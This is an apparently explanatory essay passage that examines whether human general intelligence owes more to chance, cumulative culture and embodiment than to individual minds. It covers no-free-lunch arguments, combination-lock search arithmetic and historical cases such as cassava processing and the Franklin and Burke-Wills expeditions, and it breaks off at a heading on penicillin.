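# Is Human General Intelligence Overestimated? Chance, Accumulated Trial and Error, and Embodiment in Human Achievement

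## The claim and its parts

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many different domains, and humans are the usual example. Their ancestors foraged in small groups, yet people now fly, do algebra and treat infections, and have walked on the Moon. The familiar explanation is the power of the human mind. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes people's ability to fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a whale to "the sheer versatility of our minds".

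Some writers think this gives individual minds too much credit. They argue that the aircraft and the submarine owe more to lucky accidents, the failed attempts of many people, and knowledge that each generation passed on to the next. Some also conclude that artificial intelligence (AI) could not do what humans do without this history and setting. The whole claim has four parts.

1. Chance plays a large part in breakthroughs.
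2. Populations accumulate most of what passes for human ability, and individuals absorb it.
3. Human thought depends on having a body and on living among other people.
4. An AI without these things therefore could not match humans.

Parts 1 to 3 describe people, and part 4 is an inference about machines. Few writers accept all four, and writers who agree about people often disagree about AI.

### Chance, accumulation and embodiment

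"Chance" in this debate covers more than luck. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, name three sources of innovation: small improvements, lucky mistakes, and recombination, the joining of existing ideas. People usually understand only part of why a technique works. On this account, that is enough for small improvements, while large leaps come mostly from lucky mistakes and recombination. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also rate recombination well above luck as a source of further innovation, so their view allows a role for people who know which ideas to combine.

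*Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) makes the ambiguity clearer with a mathematical model. It treats innovation as a search for designs that an inventor can assemble from a stock of components. As the stock grows, a component that was nearly useless can become more useful than one that looked better, and the paper reports such crossovers in data from language, cooking and technology. A crossover looks like serendipity when nobody expected it, but it is still an opportunity for strategy if somebody could have predicted it. The historical record mostly shows what people did not foresee. To conclude that intelligence played no part, we would need to show that they could not have foreseen it.

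The part about accumulation has the most developed science behind it. Its central idea is cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations as people copy and improve what others have found. *Eureka!*, a 2016 review of research on innovation, identifies the hallmark of cumulative culture as the repeated modification of a practice so that it becomes more complex or more efficient, which researchers also call cultural ratcheting. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, build a general theory of human cleverness on cumulative culture. They treat a population of connected people as a "collective brain", the unit that innovates, and argue that its output depends on its size, how well its members are connected, how faithfully they pass on what they know and how differently they think. They use the phrase "myth of the heroic brain" for the belief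 that inventions come from the raw processing power of single brains.

Their theory does not imply that individuals are stupid. The human brain gained some 56 billion neurons over about two million years, and Henrich and Muthukrishna hold that natural selection favoured this growth for learning from others and teaching them, rather than for solving problems alone. What people learn then makes them better thinkers. Counting systems and fractions are inventions, and a child who has learned them can solve problems that an equally gifted child without them could not. The same person will also look more creative in a larger network because they have access to more ideas. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues state the idea in its most extreme form, saying that an innovation does not need a particular innovator, just as a thought does not need a particular neuron. This is a much stronger claim than that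 innovators depend on others, and it needs separate evidence.

Intelligence tests cannot establish how much of a person's ability comes from culture. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The statistical factor behind this tendency, called the g factor, describes how people differ from one another. But nearly everyone who takes these tests grew up with language, numbers and some schooling, so differences in g provide little evidence of how much they all depend on those things. A person can score far above average and still have learned almost every method that helps on the test.

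Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts on the world, and the embodiment thesis holds that thought depends on this. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, draws the thesis from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argue that people build abstract concepts from bodily ones, such as understanding from grasping and "more" from seeing things pile up. Bakshi lists embodiment and participation in culture among 23 candidate requirements for general intelligence, but concedes that the strongest version of the thesis, that no system without a body could be generally intelligent, goes beyond the available evidence.

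*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) proposes that stronger version as a hypothesis, in which embodiment is necessary but perhaps not sufficient. One ground is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. But they all also consume oxygen, and nobody thinks that thought requires it, so the observation may suggest the hypothesis but lends it little support. The other ground is that the behaviour of octopuses, dolphins or chimpanzees is continuous with that of humans. This concerns how intelligence arose on Earth and does not rule out its arising in other ways.

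### Conclusions that writers draw for AI

Several contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been discussed, have applied these ideas to machines. *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless* (George3d6, 2019) argues that the world already has more than seven billion general intelligences, many of them available for under two dollars an hour, and that nobody thinks a shortage of them is what holds back progress. It says progress comes from using existing tools to build better ones, which takes materials and factory time as well as thought. A superhuman AI would face the same limits, and its makers would struggle to define or test its superiority.

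George3d6 widened the argument in a second essay two years later, claiming that control over nature or society is seldom limited by a lack of the kind of thinking that people can put into words, code or equations, because experiments take time and power depends on the cooperation of others. The essay also suggests, closer to part 4, that only a human brain may be able to simulate other people accurately with a practical amount of resources.

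*Limits to Learning* extends Henrich's work. It attributes the difference between humans and chimpanzees to the human habit of imitation, with little or no difference in individual intelligence. It also argues that data gathered from reality by trial and error limits every learner, including an AI, so no single machine could leap far ahead of what those around it already know. A large group of machines might still develop its own culture, which the essay considers the real danger.

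In 2024, Will Pearson asked the forum what human generality consists of. There are at least two possible answers. People may do well at many things because their brains are good at solving all kinds of problems, or because they are good at learning solutions that society already has. If the second answer is right, an AI might become general by learning those same solutions, and its progress would then slow once it ran out of existing solutions to learn.

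These arguments mostly concern how fast an AI could advance and how much difference it would make. Metro Silicon Valley's *Why Human Intelligence Thrives Where Machines Fail* goes further and argues from chance and embodiment that AI is not heading for general intelligence. It claims that people gain insight through accidents of living in the world, such as Einstein looking at a clock from a train or the dream that revealed the structure of benzene. Even if both stories are accurate, each is about someone with long training in the subject, and neither shows why a machine could not benefit from accidents too.

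In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that people today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, and that the differences that matter are in knowledge and tools. They consider AI another tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use it. They see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two.

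### Three meanings of "human intelligence"

That last argument depends on what the machine is compared with, and "human intelligence" can mean at least three things. It can mean a person with a normal brain who has learned nothing from anyone, an educated person who has absorbed a share of what a society knows, or humanity as a whole, with its specialists, records, instruments and institutions.

Nobody has met a healthy adult without culture, so statements about such a person are largely guesswork. *Limits to Learning*, in a reply to a reader, predicts that a hypothetical feral child with an IQ of 200 would not invent language or even a hand axe. Real feral children are poor evidence for this, since neglect may also harm them in other ways.

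The other two meanings are easily confused. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) distinguish the broad competence of an average educated adult from the capacity of the species to produce a specialist for almost any task. They deny that either deserves the word "general", a point on which their co-author Yann LeCun disagrees with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The definitions of artificial general intelligence they collect also set very different standards. One requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". Another, from Hassabis, requires the ability to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", and no single human can do all of those.

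Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that people credit one another with general intelligence on far weaker evidence than current language models have already provided. People still consider a doctor generally intelligent even if she cannot compose music or repair an engine.

Humanity's collective achievements depend on much besides thinking. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. By contrast, Patel notes, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, grew powerful.

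Whether the claim holds depends on what it means, as an example from George3d6 shows. Max Planck, the German physicist, took the first step towards quantum theory in 1900 with a law for the radiation that hot bodies give off. Suppose someone with Planck's gifts had grown up in a Neolithic tribe of hunter-gatherers. That person might have become a particularly clever hunter or shaman, but could not have found the law, which required mathematics, a theory of heat and precise measurements that other people had supplied.

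Whether human intelligence produced quantum theory depends on whether the term means a brain without culture, an educated person, or humanity as a whole. A brain without culture could not have produced it. Planck could with his education in physics, but not if he had grown up as a hunter in the tribe, where he would have learned far more about following game. Humanity as a whole did produce the theory, and at this level Planck is replaceable. George3d6 guesses that without him it would have arrived a few years late. An AI that can derive Planck's law from textbooks likewise outdoes the hunter at physics and may equal a good student. This doesn't show whether it could have found the law with only the knowledge of 1899, or whether a population of such systems could have built up physics from nothing.

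The example proves less about Planck than it may seem to. He needed his culture to discover the law, but many physicists in 1900 could read the same journals, and not all of them found it. When a result requires both an able person and a culture with enough accumulated knowledge, neither has a fixed share of the credit, just as nobody can divide the area of a rectangle between its length and its width.

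### The step from people to machines

Parts 1 to 3 could all be true and part 4 still false. Inferring part 4 from them requires the further premise that a machine has no substitute for what people gain from luck, from their predecessors and from their bodies.

A computer that can easily test its attempts has a fairly obvious substitute for human trial and error. *Limits to Learning* grants this for the board game Go, where AlphaGo Zero played against itself and so had virtually unlimited data, but objects that there is no such simulator for reality. The substitute for accumulated knowledge is the written record. Bakshi replies that a system trained on records has the products of cultural transmission without taking part in the process, in which people cite, dispute and extend one another's work. How much this matters depends on how much know-how is never written down, and on whether AI systems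 can add to the shared stock of knowledge as well as draw on it.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, distinguish embodiment from grounding, the consistent link between symbols and things outside them that gives the symbols meaning. They define intelligence by four properties (motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience) and argue that a purely digital agent could have all four if it acted in an environment that responded in a regular way. Their conclusion depends on this definition, because they allow that a feel for physical objects may require a body but don't count it as a requirement for intelligence. Someone who wants a machine to work as a plumber need not accept that exclusion. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly argues that nobody can understand human intelligence without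 considering the body, but that the notion of intelligence in general should not presuppose a particular body, or any body at all.

A low estimate of what an individual contributes can count in favour of AI. If one person adds little to what culture supplies, a machine that has absorbed the culture needs to add only a little to equal that person. The same estimate makes humanity as a whole harder to equal, since its achievements rest on billions of lives and a very long series of trials in the real world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes, who all write about AI risk, have discussed what human history implies for machines. Asking whether AI "matches" humans is also too simple for many comparisons. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in patterns unfamiliar in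 humans, so a single scale would mislead.

The evidence comes from several fields. Mathematical arguments address how general any learner can be and how much random search can achieve. The part about chance draws on histories of single discoveries and on statistics about scientific careers and inventions that several people made at about the same time. The part about accumulation draws on comparisons of large and small populations and on laboratory experiments in which groups improve a technology. Tests of apes, children and gifted adults help separate individuals' own abilities from what they learn from others. Studies of people with limited movement, senses or social contact help show how far thought depends on a body and on other people. The record of AI systems tests the inference to machines most directly, because a single machine that performs a task without a body refutes the claim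 that the task requires one.

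## Mathematical arguments about generality and random search

Some researchers use a theorem about search to argue that no mind can be general, so human intelligence must be narrower than people think. A short calculation of how fast possibilities multiply also shows that there is a limit to what chance alone could have achieved, even with billions of people trying.

### The no free lunch theorem

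Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied tasks in which someone looks for a good option among a finite number of candidates, such as the shortest route for a delivery driver. A problem, in their sense, is a rule that gives each candidate a score. A search algorithm tests one candidate, sees its score, and uses all the scores so far to choose the next, never testing the same candidate twice. Let a and b be any two such algorithms, let each test m candidates, and let d be any list of m scores. Then

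Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where each sum runs over every possible problem f, and P is the probability that the algorithm obtains the scores d on that problem. If all possible problems count equally, then, every search algorithm does equally well on average, by any measure that depends only on the scores. A clever method does no better than picking candidates at random. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds a stranger case. If the goal is to find the lowest point of a landscape, a method that heads uphill does as well on average as one that heads downhill.

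An example with four boxes in a row shows why. Each box is empty or holds a coin, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements. Ann always opens the boxes from left to right. Ben also starts on the left, but jumps to the far right if the first box is empty. After two boxes, each of them has found at least one coin in 12 of the 16 arrangements. No other way of choosing two boxes could do better, because whatever the opened boxes contain, exactly half of the arrangements still possible put a coin in any given unopened box.

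Now suppose that there are always exactly two coins, in neighbouring boxes. Only three arrangements remain. Ann needs two openings on average to find a coin, while someone who opens the second box and then, if necessary, the third needs only one and a third. The two methods no longer perform equally well because the arrangements now follow a pattern that suits one method better.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show exactly when every algorithm does equally well. If all the problems in a set are equally likely, this happens if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. The set with neighbouring coins is not closed under permutation, because shuffling can separate the coins. By their formula, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of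 four-box problems are closed, and the proportion quickly becomes negligible as the number of candidates grows. They also prove that a set is not closed if its problems never have the steepest possible jumps in score between neighbours. Most practical problems lack such jumps; for example, a little more salt usually changes a soup only a little.

A related theorem covers learning from examples. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states that, for any given level of error, all learning algorithms have that error in the same number of possible situations. The theorem relies on the same equal weighting.

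### The argument that humans are specialised

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the theorem when they reject definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that demand true generality. They also argue against human generality from evolution, which they think shaped people for the skills needed to survive in the physical world. Walking and recognising objects feel easy to people but are hard for machines, while the reverse is true of chess, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, looks good at chess only in comparison with other humans, who are all bad at it, since an ordinary programmer can now write software that plays much better than he does.

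The chess example is weaker than it looks because it concerns how well people perform. Generality is a matter of how many things they can learn, so a creature could be mediocre at everything and still be general.

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, had offered a better example in 2019, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021). About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose somebody cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information as before, but LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Connections in the visual cortex are mostly local, which suits input where neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the picture. Nobody has run this experiment, but the reasoning matches that of the four boxes. Human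 vision depends on an assumption about neighbours, and shuffling makes it false. A learner without that assumption would do equally well before and after the shuffling, but would probably need more examples to learn ordinary sight.

Yampolskiy also quotes François Chollet, an AI researcher who had used the theorem in a 2017 essay to argue against an intelligence explosion. Chollet observes that people are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a set of points. When psychologists asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. The two tasks look similar, so the gap suggests that people rely on something narrower than a general method for solving route problems. Yampolskiy adds tasks at which machines succeed and unaided people apparently cannot, such as telling whether someone smokes from a photograph of their retina.

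### General and universal intelligence

In December 2025 LeCun, who was then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, took the argument to a wider audience on a podcast, saying that people think they are general because they can conceive only of problems they can handle. Sullivan reports in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* that LeCun referred to "lots of mathematical arguments for this" and dismissed the whole concept of general intelligence.

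Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, but for him generality concerns what a system could learn in principle. A Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. Hassabis considers brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for Carlsen, Hassabis found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could play chess so well, or invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 at all.

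Goldfeder and colleagues, writing two months later, doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. They say it would make no difference if it were, because people have limited memory, time and attention and so can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". Counting the possible rules supports this claim. There are 16 possible rules for answering yes or no to two binary inputs, one for each arrangement of four coins. With ten binary inputs there are about 10³⁰⁸, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A brain receives millions of inputs and can represent almost none of the possible rules that relate them to an answer.

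But no machine can learn most of these rules either. By this count, humans, chess programs and every AI that anyone could build are all specialised, and it gives no reason to think humans are more specialised than the rest. Nearly all of the rules are also lists of answers with no pattern, which a person or machine could learn only by memorising them, so being unable to learn them hardly matters for science or engineering.

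Hassabis's distinction is standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AGI for a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, and "universal AI" for the theoretical limit of intelligence, represented by a formal agent called AIXI that no real computer could run. Someone can therefore deny that people are universal and still call them general. But Hassabis's argument has a gap. What a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory is weak evidence of what a person can learn in a lifetime. The 747, which thousands of engineers designed, is mainly evidence of what humanity can do collectively.

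### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem would count against human generality in practice only if the problems people face resembled a random draw from all possible problems, and they do not. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) tests this with compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, so data with a pattern has low complexity and random data has no program shorter than itself. Almost no data sets drawn in the way the theorem assumes can be compressed much, whereas real ones compress well. The paper also finds that neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, are biased toward simple patterns from the start. The biases of networks designed for images are useful even on tables of unrelated data. So a broad bias toward simplicity can help with many kinds of real problem, which gives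 some support for a limited but useful kind of generality.

The theorem does have a bearing on the real world. Wolpert insists that the equal weighting was a mathematical tool, not a claim about reality, but also that the existence of structure does not by itself favour any particular method. For example, if the two coins always lay at opposite ends of the row, the person who starts with the second box would do worse than Ann. How well a method performs depends on how closely it matches the problems it is applied to, so anyone who does better than chance across many real problems must have assumptions that fit the world.

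People could have acquired those assumptions from evolution, their own experience or other people. The theorem holds in all three cases, so it cannot help determine how much of human ability is individual and how much is cultural.

The theorem alone does not support two other arguments. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI containing many algorithms could escape the theorem by choosing the right one for each problem. But a procedure for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too. In Wolpert's illustration, one scientist picks the method that did best on test data and another picks the method that did worst, yet over all possible problems the second does as well as the first. Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem as the claim that, because energy is finite, a system that spreads its effort over many tasks will do worse at each than a specialist. That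 may often be true, but the theorem is not about energy or effort. Whether breadth reduces performance depends on how much the tasks have in common, and they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure.

### Blind search by billions of people

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave a mathematical reason to doubt that modern science and technology are simply the attempts that happened to work among the many that people made over ten thousand years. He was answering Will Pearson, who had asked LessWrong what human generality consists of. The number of attempts a brute-force search needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, meaning the number of separate things that must be right at once, so ten billion people searching blindly are hardly better than one.

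If ten billion people each had a copy of the same combination lock, with dials numbered from 0 to 9, and each tried one combination a second for 30 years without repeating anyone else's attempt, together they would make about 10¹⁹ tries. That would cover about a tenth of the combinations on a lock with 20 dials, and about a hundred-billionth on a lock with 30. One person working alone for the same 30 years would make about 10⁹ tries, enough for a lock with nine dials. Adding everyone else extends the search by only ten dials, because each further dial takes ten times as many searchers.

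Intelligence would not help with this lock either. Only one combination opens it and all the others fail in the same way, so shuffling the combinations gives another lock of the same type. This meets Igel and Toussaint's condition for the no free lunch theorem, so an intelligent searcher needs as many tries on average as an unintelligent one. People do solve problems that require getting 30 things right at once, such as building a working engine, so those problems must differ from the lock in some way that a searcher can use.

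One difference is feedback on partial success. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, a person can solve one dial at a time, with at most ten tries for each and 300 for all 30. Another difference is knowledge that rules out most combinations in advance. A locksmith might have learned that this manufacturer always sets the dials in matching pairs, which leaves 10¹⁵ of the 10³⁰ combinations. The table gives the longest time each search could take at one try a second, if the searchers solve one part at a time and immediately share what they find.

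| 30-dial lock | Tries needed at most | One person | Ten billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, no knowledge (blind search) | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²² years | 3 trillion years |
| Dials known to come in matching pairs (guided search) | 10¹⁵ | 32 million years | 28 hours |
| A click for each correct block of ten dials (partial feedback) | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 950 years | 3 seconds |
| A click for each correct dial (partial feedback) | 300 | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |

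The number of people searching makes little difference in the first row, where the task is hopeless for everyone, or in the last, where one person can easily do it alone. It matters most in the rows between. If the lock clicks for each block of ten dials, no individual could open it in a lifetime, but a large population could do so almost immediately, provided that whoever finds the first block shares it. Formal models of how population size affects technology likewise assume that people can recognise and copy a partial improvement.

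Wentworth's argument therefore refutes the crudest version of the claim, that breakthroughs are lucky draws from an enormous space of possibilities. It is weaker against the version that stresses accumulation. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced eyes and wings, because a slightly better eye is already useful and offspring inherit it. Human technology could have developed similarly, through small steps that people could test and keep.

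Some problems have more than one solution. Igel and Toussaint show that if n of N candidates are good enough, a search without repeats takes (N + 1)/(n + 1) tries on average, over all the problems that have n solutions. If 10²¹ of the lock's 10³⁰ combinations opened it, the average would be about a billion tries, which one person could make in 32 years at one per second. How much luck can achieve depends on what fraction of the possible designs work, and for most inventions nobody knows that fraction.

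### Blind variation and selective retention

Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist, proposed in 1960 that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. A thinker produces variations, tests them, and keeps those that succeed. Campbell called this process fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge", in a passage quoted in *Without Miracles*. In his theory, "blind" does not mean random, and selection occurs at every stage. The theory therefore describes search with partial feedback, unlike the kind of search that is impossible in the lock example.

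Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits to having confused the two words in earlier work. Simonton, who has done more than anyone else to apply the theory to creativity, now calls a variation blind to the extent that its creator does not know beforehand how useful it will be. The definition uses three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away. The second, u, is how useful it turns out to be, and the third, v, is how well the creator already knew this. The creativity of the idea is then

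c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 is unusual, useful and something of a gamble, and its creativity is about 0.41. A mathematician who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula scores zero, because the method comes to mind at once and is certain to work. Since the last factor is the idea's blindness, a highly creative idea must also be highly blind. Simonton acknowledges that the theory can now look like a tautology. An engineer who knew enough to see immediately that an original design would work would get little credit for creativity, but only because of how Simonton defines creativity.

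The definition also leaves out the number of possibilities, which matters most for the role of chance. One of Simonton's examples is James Watson, who used molecular models to find out how the four bases of DNA fit together inside the double helix. In Simonton's account, Watson had four combinations to try and knew that one of them had to work, so v was about 0.25 and the blindness of each try was 0.75. For a try at the silent 30-dial lock, the blindness is almost exactly 1. The two values are fairly close, but Watson's search would take two and a half tries on average, and the lock would take about 5 × 10²⁹. Most of the work in Watson's case had gone into reducing the question to four possibilities, so any credit for intelligence, or for luck, belongs mainly to that earlier work.

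Critics of the theory object that real inventors' trials are guided. Kronfeldner (2010), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings of "blind":

- **Random** variations are all equally likely.
- **Undirected** variations are no more likely to occur because they would be useful. Biologists use the word "blind" in this sense for genetic mutations, some of which are more common than others.
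- **Unjustified** variations are ones whose worth nobody knows in advance.

Kronfeldner argues that scientific ideas are often unjustified but not undirected. For example, August Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him both to form and to judge the idea that the benzene molecule is a ring. The way a mutation arises has no such link to how natural selection will test it. Research on problem-solving supports the objection more broadly, since experts usually do better than novices even on problems that call for some creativity, and what they already know makes good guesses more likely. Kronfeldner adds that defenders of the theory now accept these facts, and that the remaining dispute is largely over whether to call the process Darwinian.

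Gabora (2013) raises a different difficulty, using Pablo Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. The theory requires the sketches to be rival variations facing a common test, but each sketch changed the standards by which Picasso judged the next one.

Defenders reply that the guidance itself came from trial and error. *The Principle of Blind Variation* accepts that people seldom try things at random when they face a practical problem, but says their expectations come from earlier trials whose successes they remember. The locksmith who knows about the matching pairs must have learned this somehow, perhaps by opening many locks. The essay assumes that all knowledge has such a history. This hypothesis is reasonable but hard to test, because a defender can always suppose an earlier round of trials that nobody recorded.

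Even if the hypothesis is true, it matters who made the trials. Some of the guidance comes from natural selection and some from other people, as those who stress accumulation would expect. The rest comes from the person's own trials, many of which take place in the head. Simonton's theory explicitly includes these mental trials, in which a thinker tests successive ideas against a mental picture of the world, as in a thought experiment. Most people would call it thinking when an inventor rejects fifty designs this way before building the fifty-first, even though the inventor is using trial and error.

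## Histories of single discoveries

Inherited knowledge, luck and reasoning contribute to discoveries in very different proportions. People who make cassava safe to eat mostly follow inherited practice, the discovery of penicillin began with an accident, and two mathematicians calculated Neptune's position before anyone had recognised it as a planet.

### How people make bitter cassava safe

Cassava is a South American shrub whose starchy roots are a staple food for hundreds of millions of people. Its bitter varieties contain enough of a compound called linamarin to poison anyone who eats the roots unprocessed. According to *Konzo*, an article about a paralysis of the legs that cassava can cause, the plant's cells store linamarin apart from an enzyme that breaks it down. Grating or chewing brings the two together and produces cyanide, which cooks can wash out or drive off. But boiling or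 frying whole roots usually leaves at least half of the cyanide behind, probably because heat disables the enzyme, according to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*.

Slate Star Codex (2019) reviews Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* and quotes Henrich on how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon deal with this. Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, leave the rest for two days, and then bake it. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

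Henrich asks what would happen if a self-reliant mother tried to save time by dropping some of the steps in processing cassava. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents vomiting, so a shorter method would seem to work. Years later her family might develop goitre or nerve damage, and she would have little reason to blame the cassava. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* adds that harmful amounts of cyanide can be too small to taste. Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque, meaning that its users cannot easily tell what each step does. They do not need to know the chemistry if they copy the procedure faithfully.

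The early steps in processing cassava have noticeable effects but the last ones don't, so it is unclear how anyone found them. Henrich suggested an answer in an interview with Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. Households that happen to process cassava more thoroughly stay healthier and have more children. Their neighbours notice this and copy many of their habits, including their recipes. A population can therefore adopt more thorough processing even if no individual has noticed that it improves health.

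Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the process is so blind. The laborious early steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The final wait takes time but little effort. Darna Dufour, who did most of the research Henrich relies on, told them that the wait makes the bread more sour and gives it a texture Tukanoans prefer. The Tukanoans would then have a good reason for every step, though not always the medical one. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have come to like the taste because they were used to it, and suggest offering bread made with and without the wait to people from other cultures.

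The detoxification may have begun as a side effect of preserving cassava. People can eat sweet varieties after boiling them, but some also grate and dry them to make flour that keeps. On one hypothesis, Amazonians first developed this process for storage, which then allowed them to plant bitter varieties safely. Farmers consider bitter varieties more productive and better protected against pests. Researchers do not yet know enough about the ancestry of the varieties to test this hypothesis, but Wilson and Dufour (2002) note in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?* that the Tukanoans mainly grow high-cyanide cassava although low-cyanide varieties are available.

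Henrich's main evidence that the method is hard to invent comes from Africa. The Portuguese brought cassava there from the early seventeenth century without the Amazonian procedures, and cyanide poisoning is still a health problem. But many African communities have developed methods that work about as well as the Amazonian ones, so the test is imperfect. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* reports that bitter roots put through the usual 10-to-14-day procedure on Idjwi, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were already safe by the fourth day.

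Poverty also causes cassava poisoning among people who know how to process the root. The physician Hans Rosling investigated an epidemic of paralysis in 1981, and a reader quotes his account in a comment on Mercier and Morin's article. Everyone in the area knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but after a terrible harvest, farmers were selling all they had and coming home so hungry that they ate roots straight from the field.

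*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that following a procedure without understanding it works while conditions stay the same, but that people often need to know why a technique works to adapt it. The history of maize illustrates both points. Ancient Mexicans soaked their maize with burnt seashells, which prevents a vitamin deficiency. Europeans adopted the plant but ignored the soaking, and Slate Star Codex reports that about three million Americans eventually fell ill. After scientists identified the missing vitamin in 1937, manufacturers could add it to flour, which made the soaking unnecessary.

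### Expeditions that starved where others lived

Slate Star Codex also retells Henrich's stories of fit, educated European explorers who starved where local people lived well. It concludes that no clever Inuit could have reasoned out how to live in the Arctic, because clever Europeans would then have done the same.

The best-known case is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to look for a sea route north of Canada. It had two ships, nearly 130 men and supplies for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in September 1846. By April 1848 Franklin and 23 others were dead. The remaining 105 men set out on foot for the mainland, and none of them survived.

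*Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died* (Bayne, 2020) compares Franklin's expedition with that of John Ross and his nephew James, who spent four winters in a nearby region between 1829 and 1833. Only three of their party of 23 died. The Rosses bought fur clothing and large amounts of salmon from the Inuit, and learned from them how to trap foxes. They never mastered building igloos, but they understood that snow keeps heat in, so they piled it over frames of spars and canvas. They also had food from an earlier shipwreck.

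Bayne doubts that Franklin's men could have done the same. They had no interpreter, and the Inuit settlement that had helped the Rosses had only about a hundred people, too few to feed so many sailors. They starved while walking along a coast that had almost no game. *Going native in the north* (2009) points out that no detailed records of the expedition have been found, so there is no direct evidence that its members scorned Inuit methods.

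The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in 1861 on their way back from crossing Australia, partly because of bad luck. According to the National Museum of Australia, they and their companion John King reached their depot at Cooper Creek about nine hours after the men waiting there had left. The explorers later came to depend on nardoo, a fern whose spore cases contain an enzyme that stops the body from absorbing vitamin B1. In a chapter of the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023), Philip Clarke explains that Aboriginal people pounded the spore cases, washed them and baked them into cakes.

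The explorers did not know that nardoo needed this treatment, and its effects did not alert them. Wills wrote in his diary that starving on it was "by no means unpleasant" apart from the weakness (quoted in Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens, *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*). He and Burke probably died of beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo too, but their preparation destroyed part of the enzyme and their varied diet supplied the vitamin. King survived because they took him in and, according to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*, looked after him for months. Two other members of the expedition had earlier lived for weeks on a little nardoo flour a day. Their Aboriginal guide, Dick, had left them in the care of local people and then fetched help.

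These histories show that being clever and well educated is not enough to survive in an unfamiliar place, but reasoning may still have played a part in developing the local techniques. The Inuit had many generations to test and improve their methods. A long series of small inventions, each requiring some thought, would be as hard to repeat in one winter as a long series of lucky accidents. The Rosses' crew also show how quickly ordinary adults can adopt other people's solutions.

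### Penicillin

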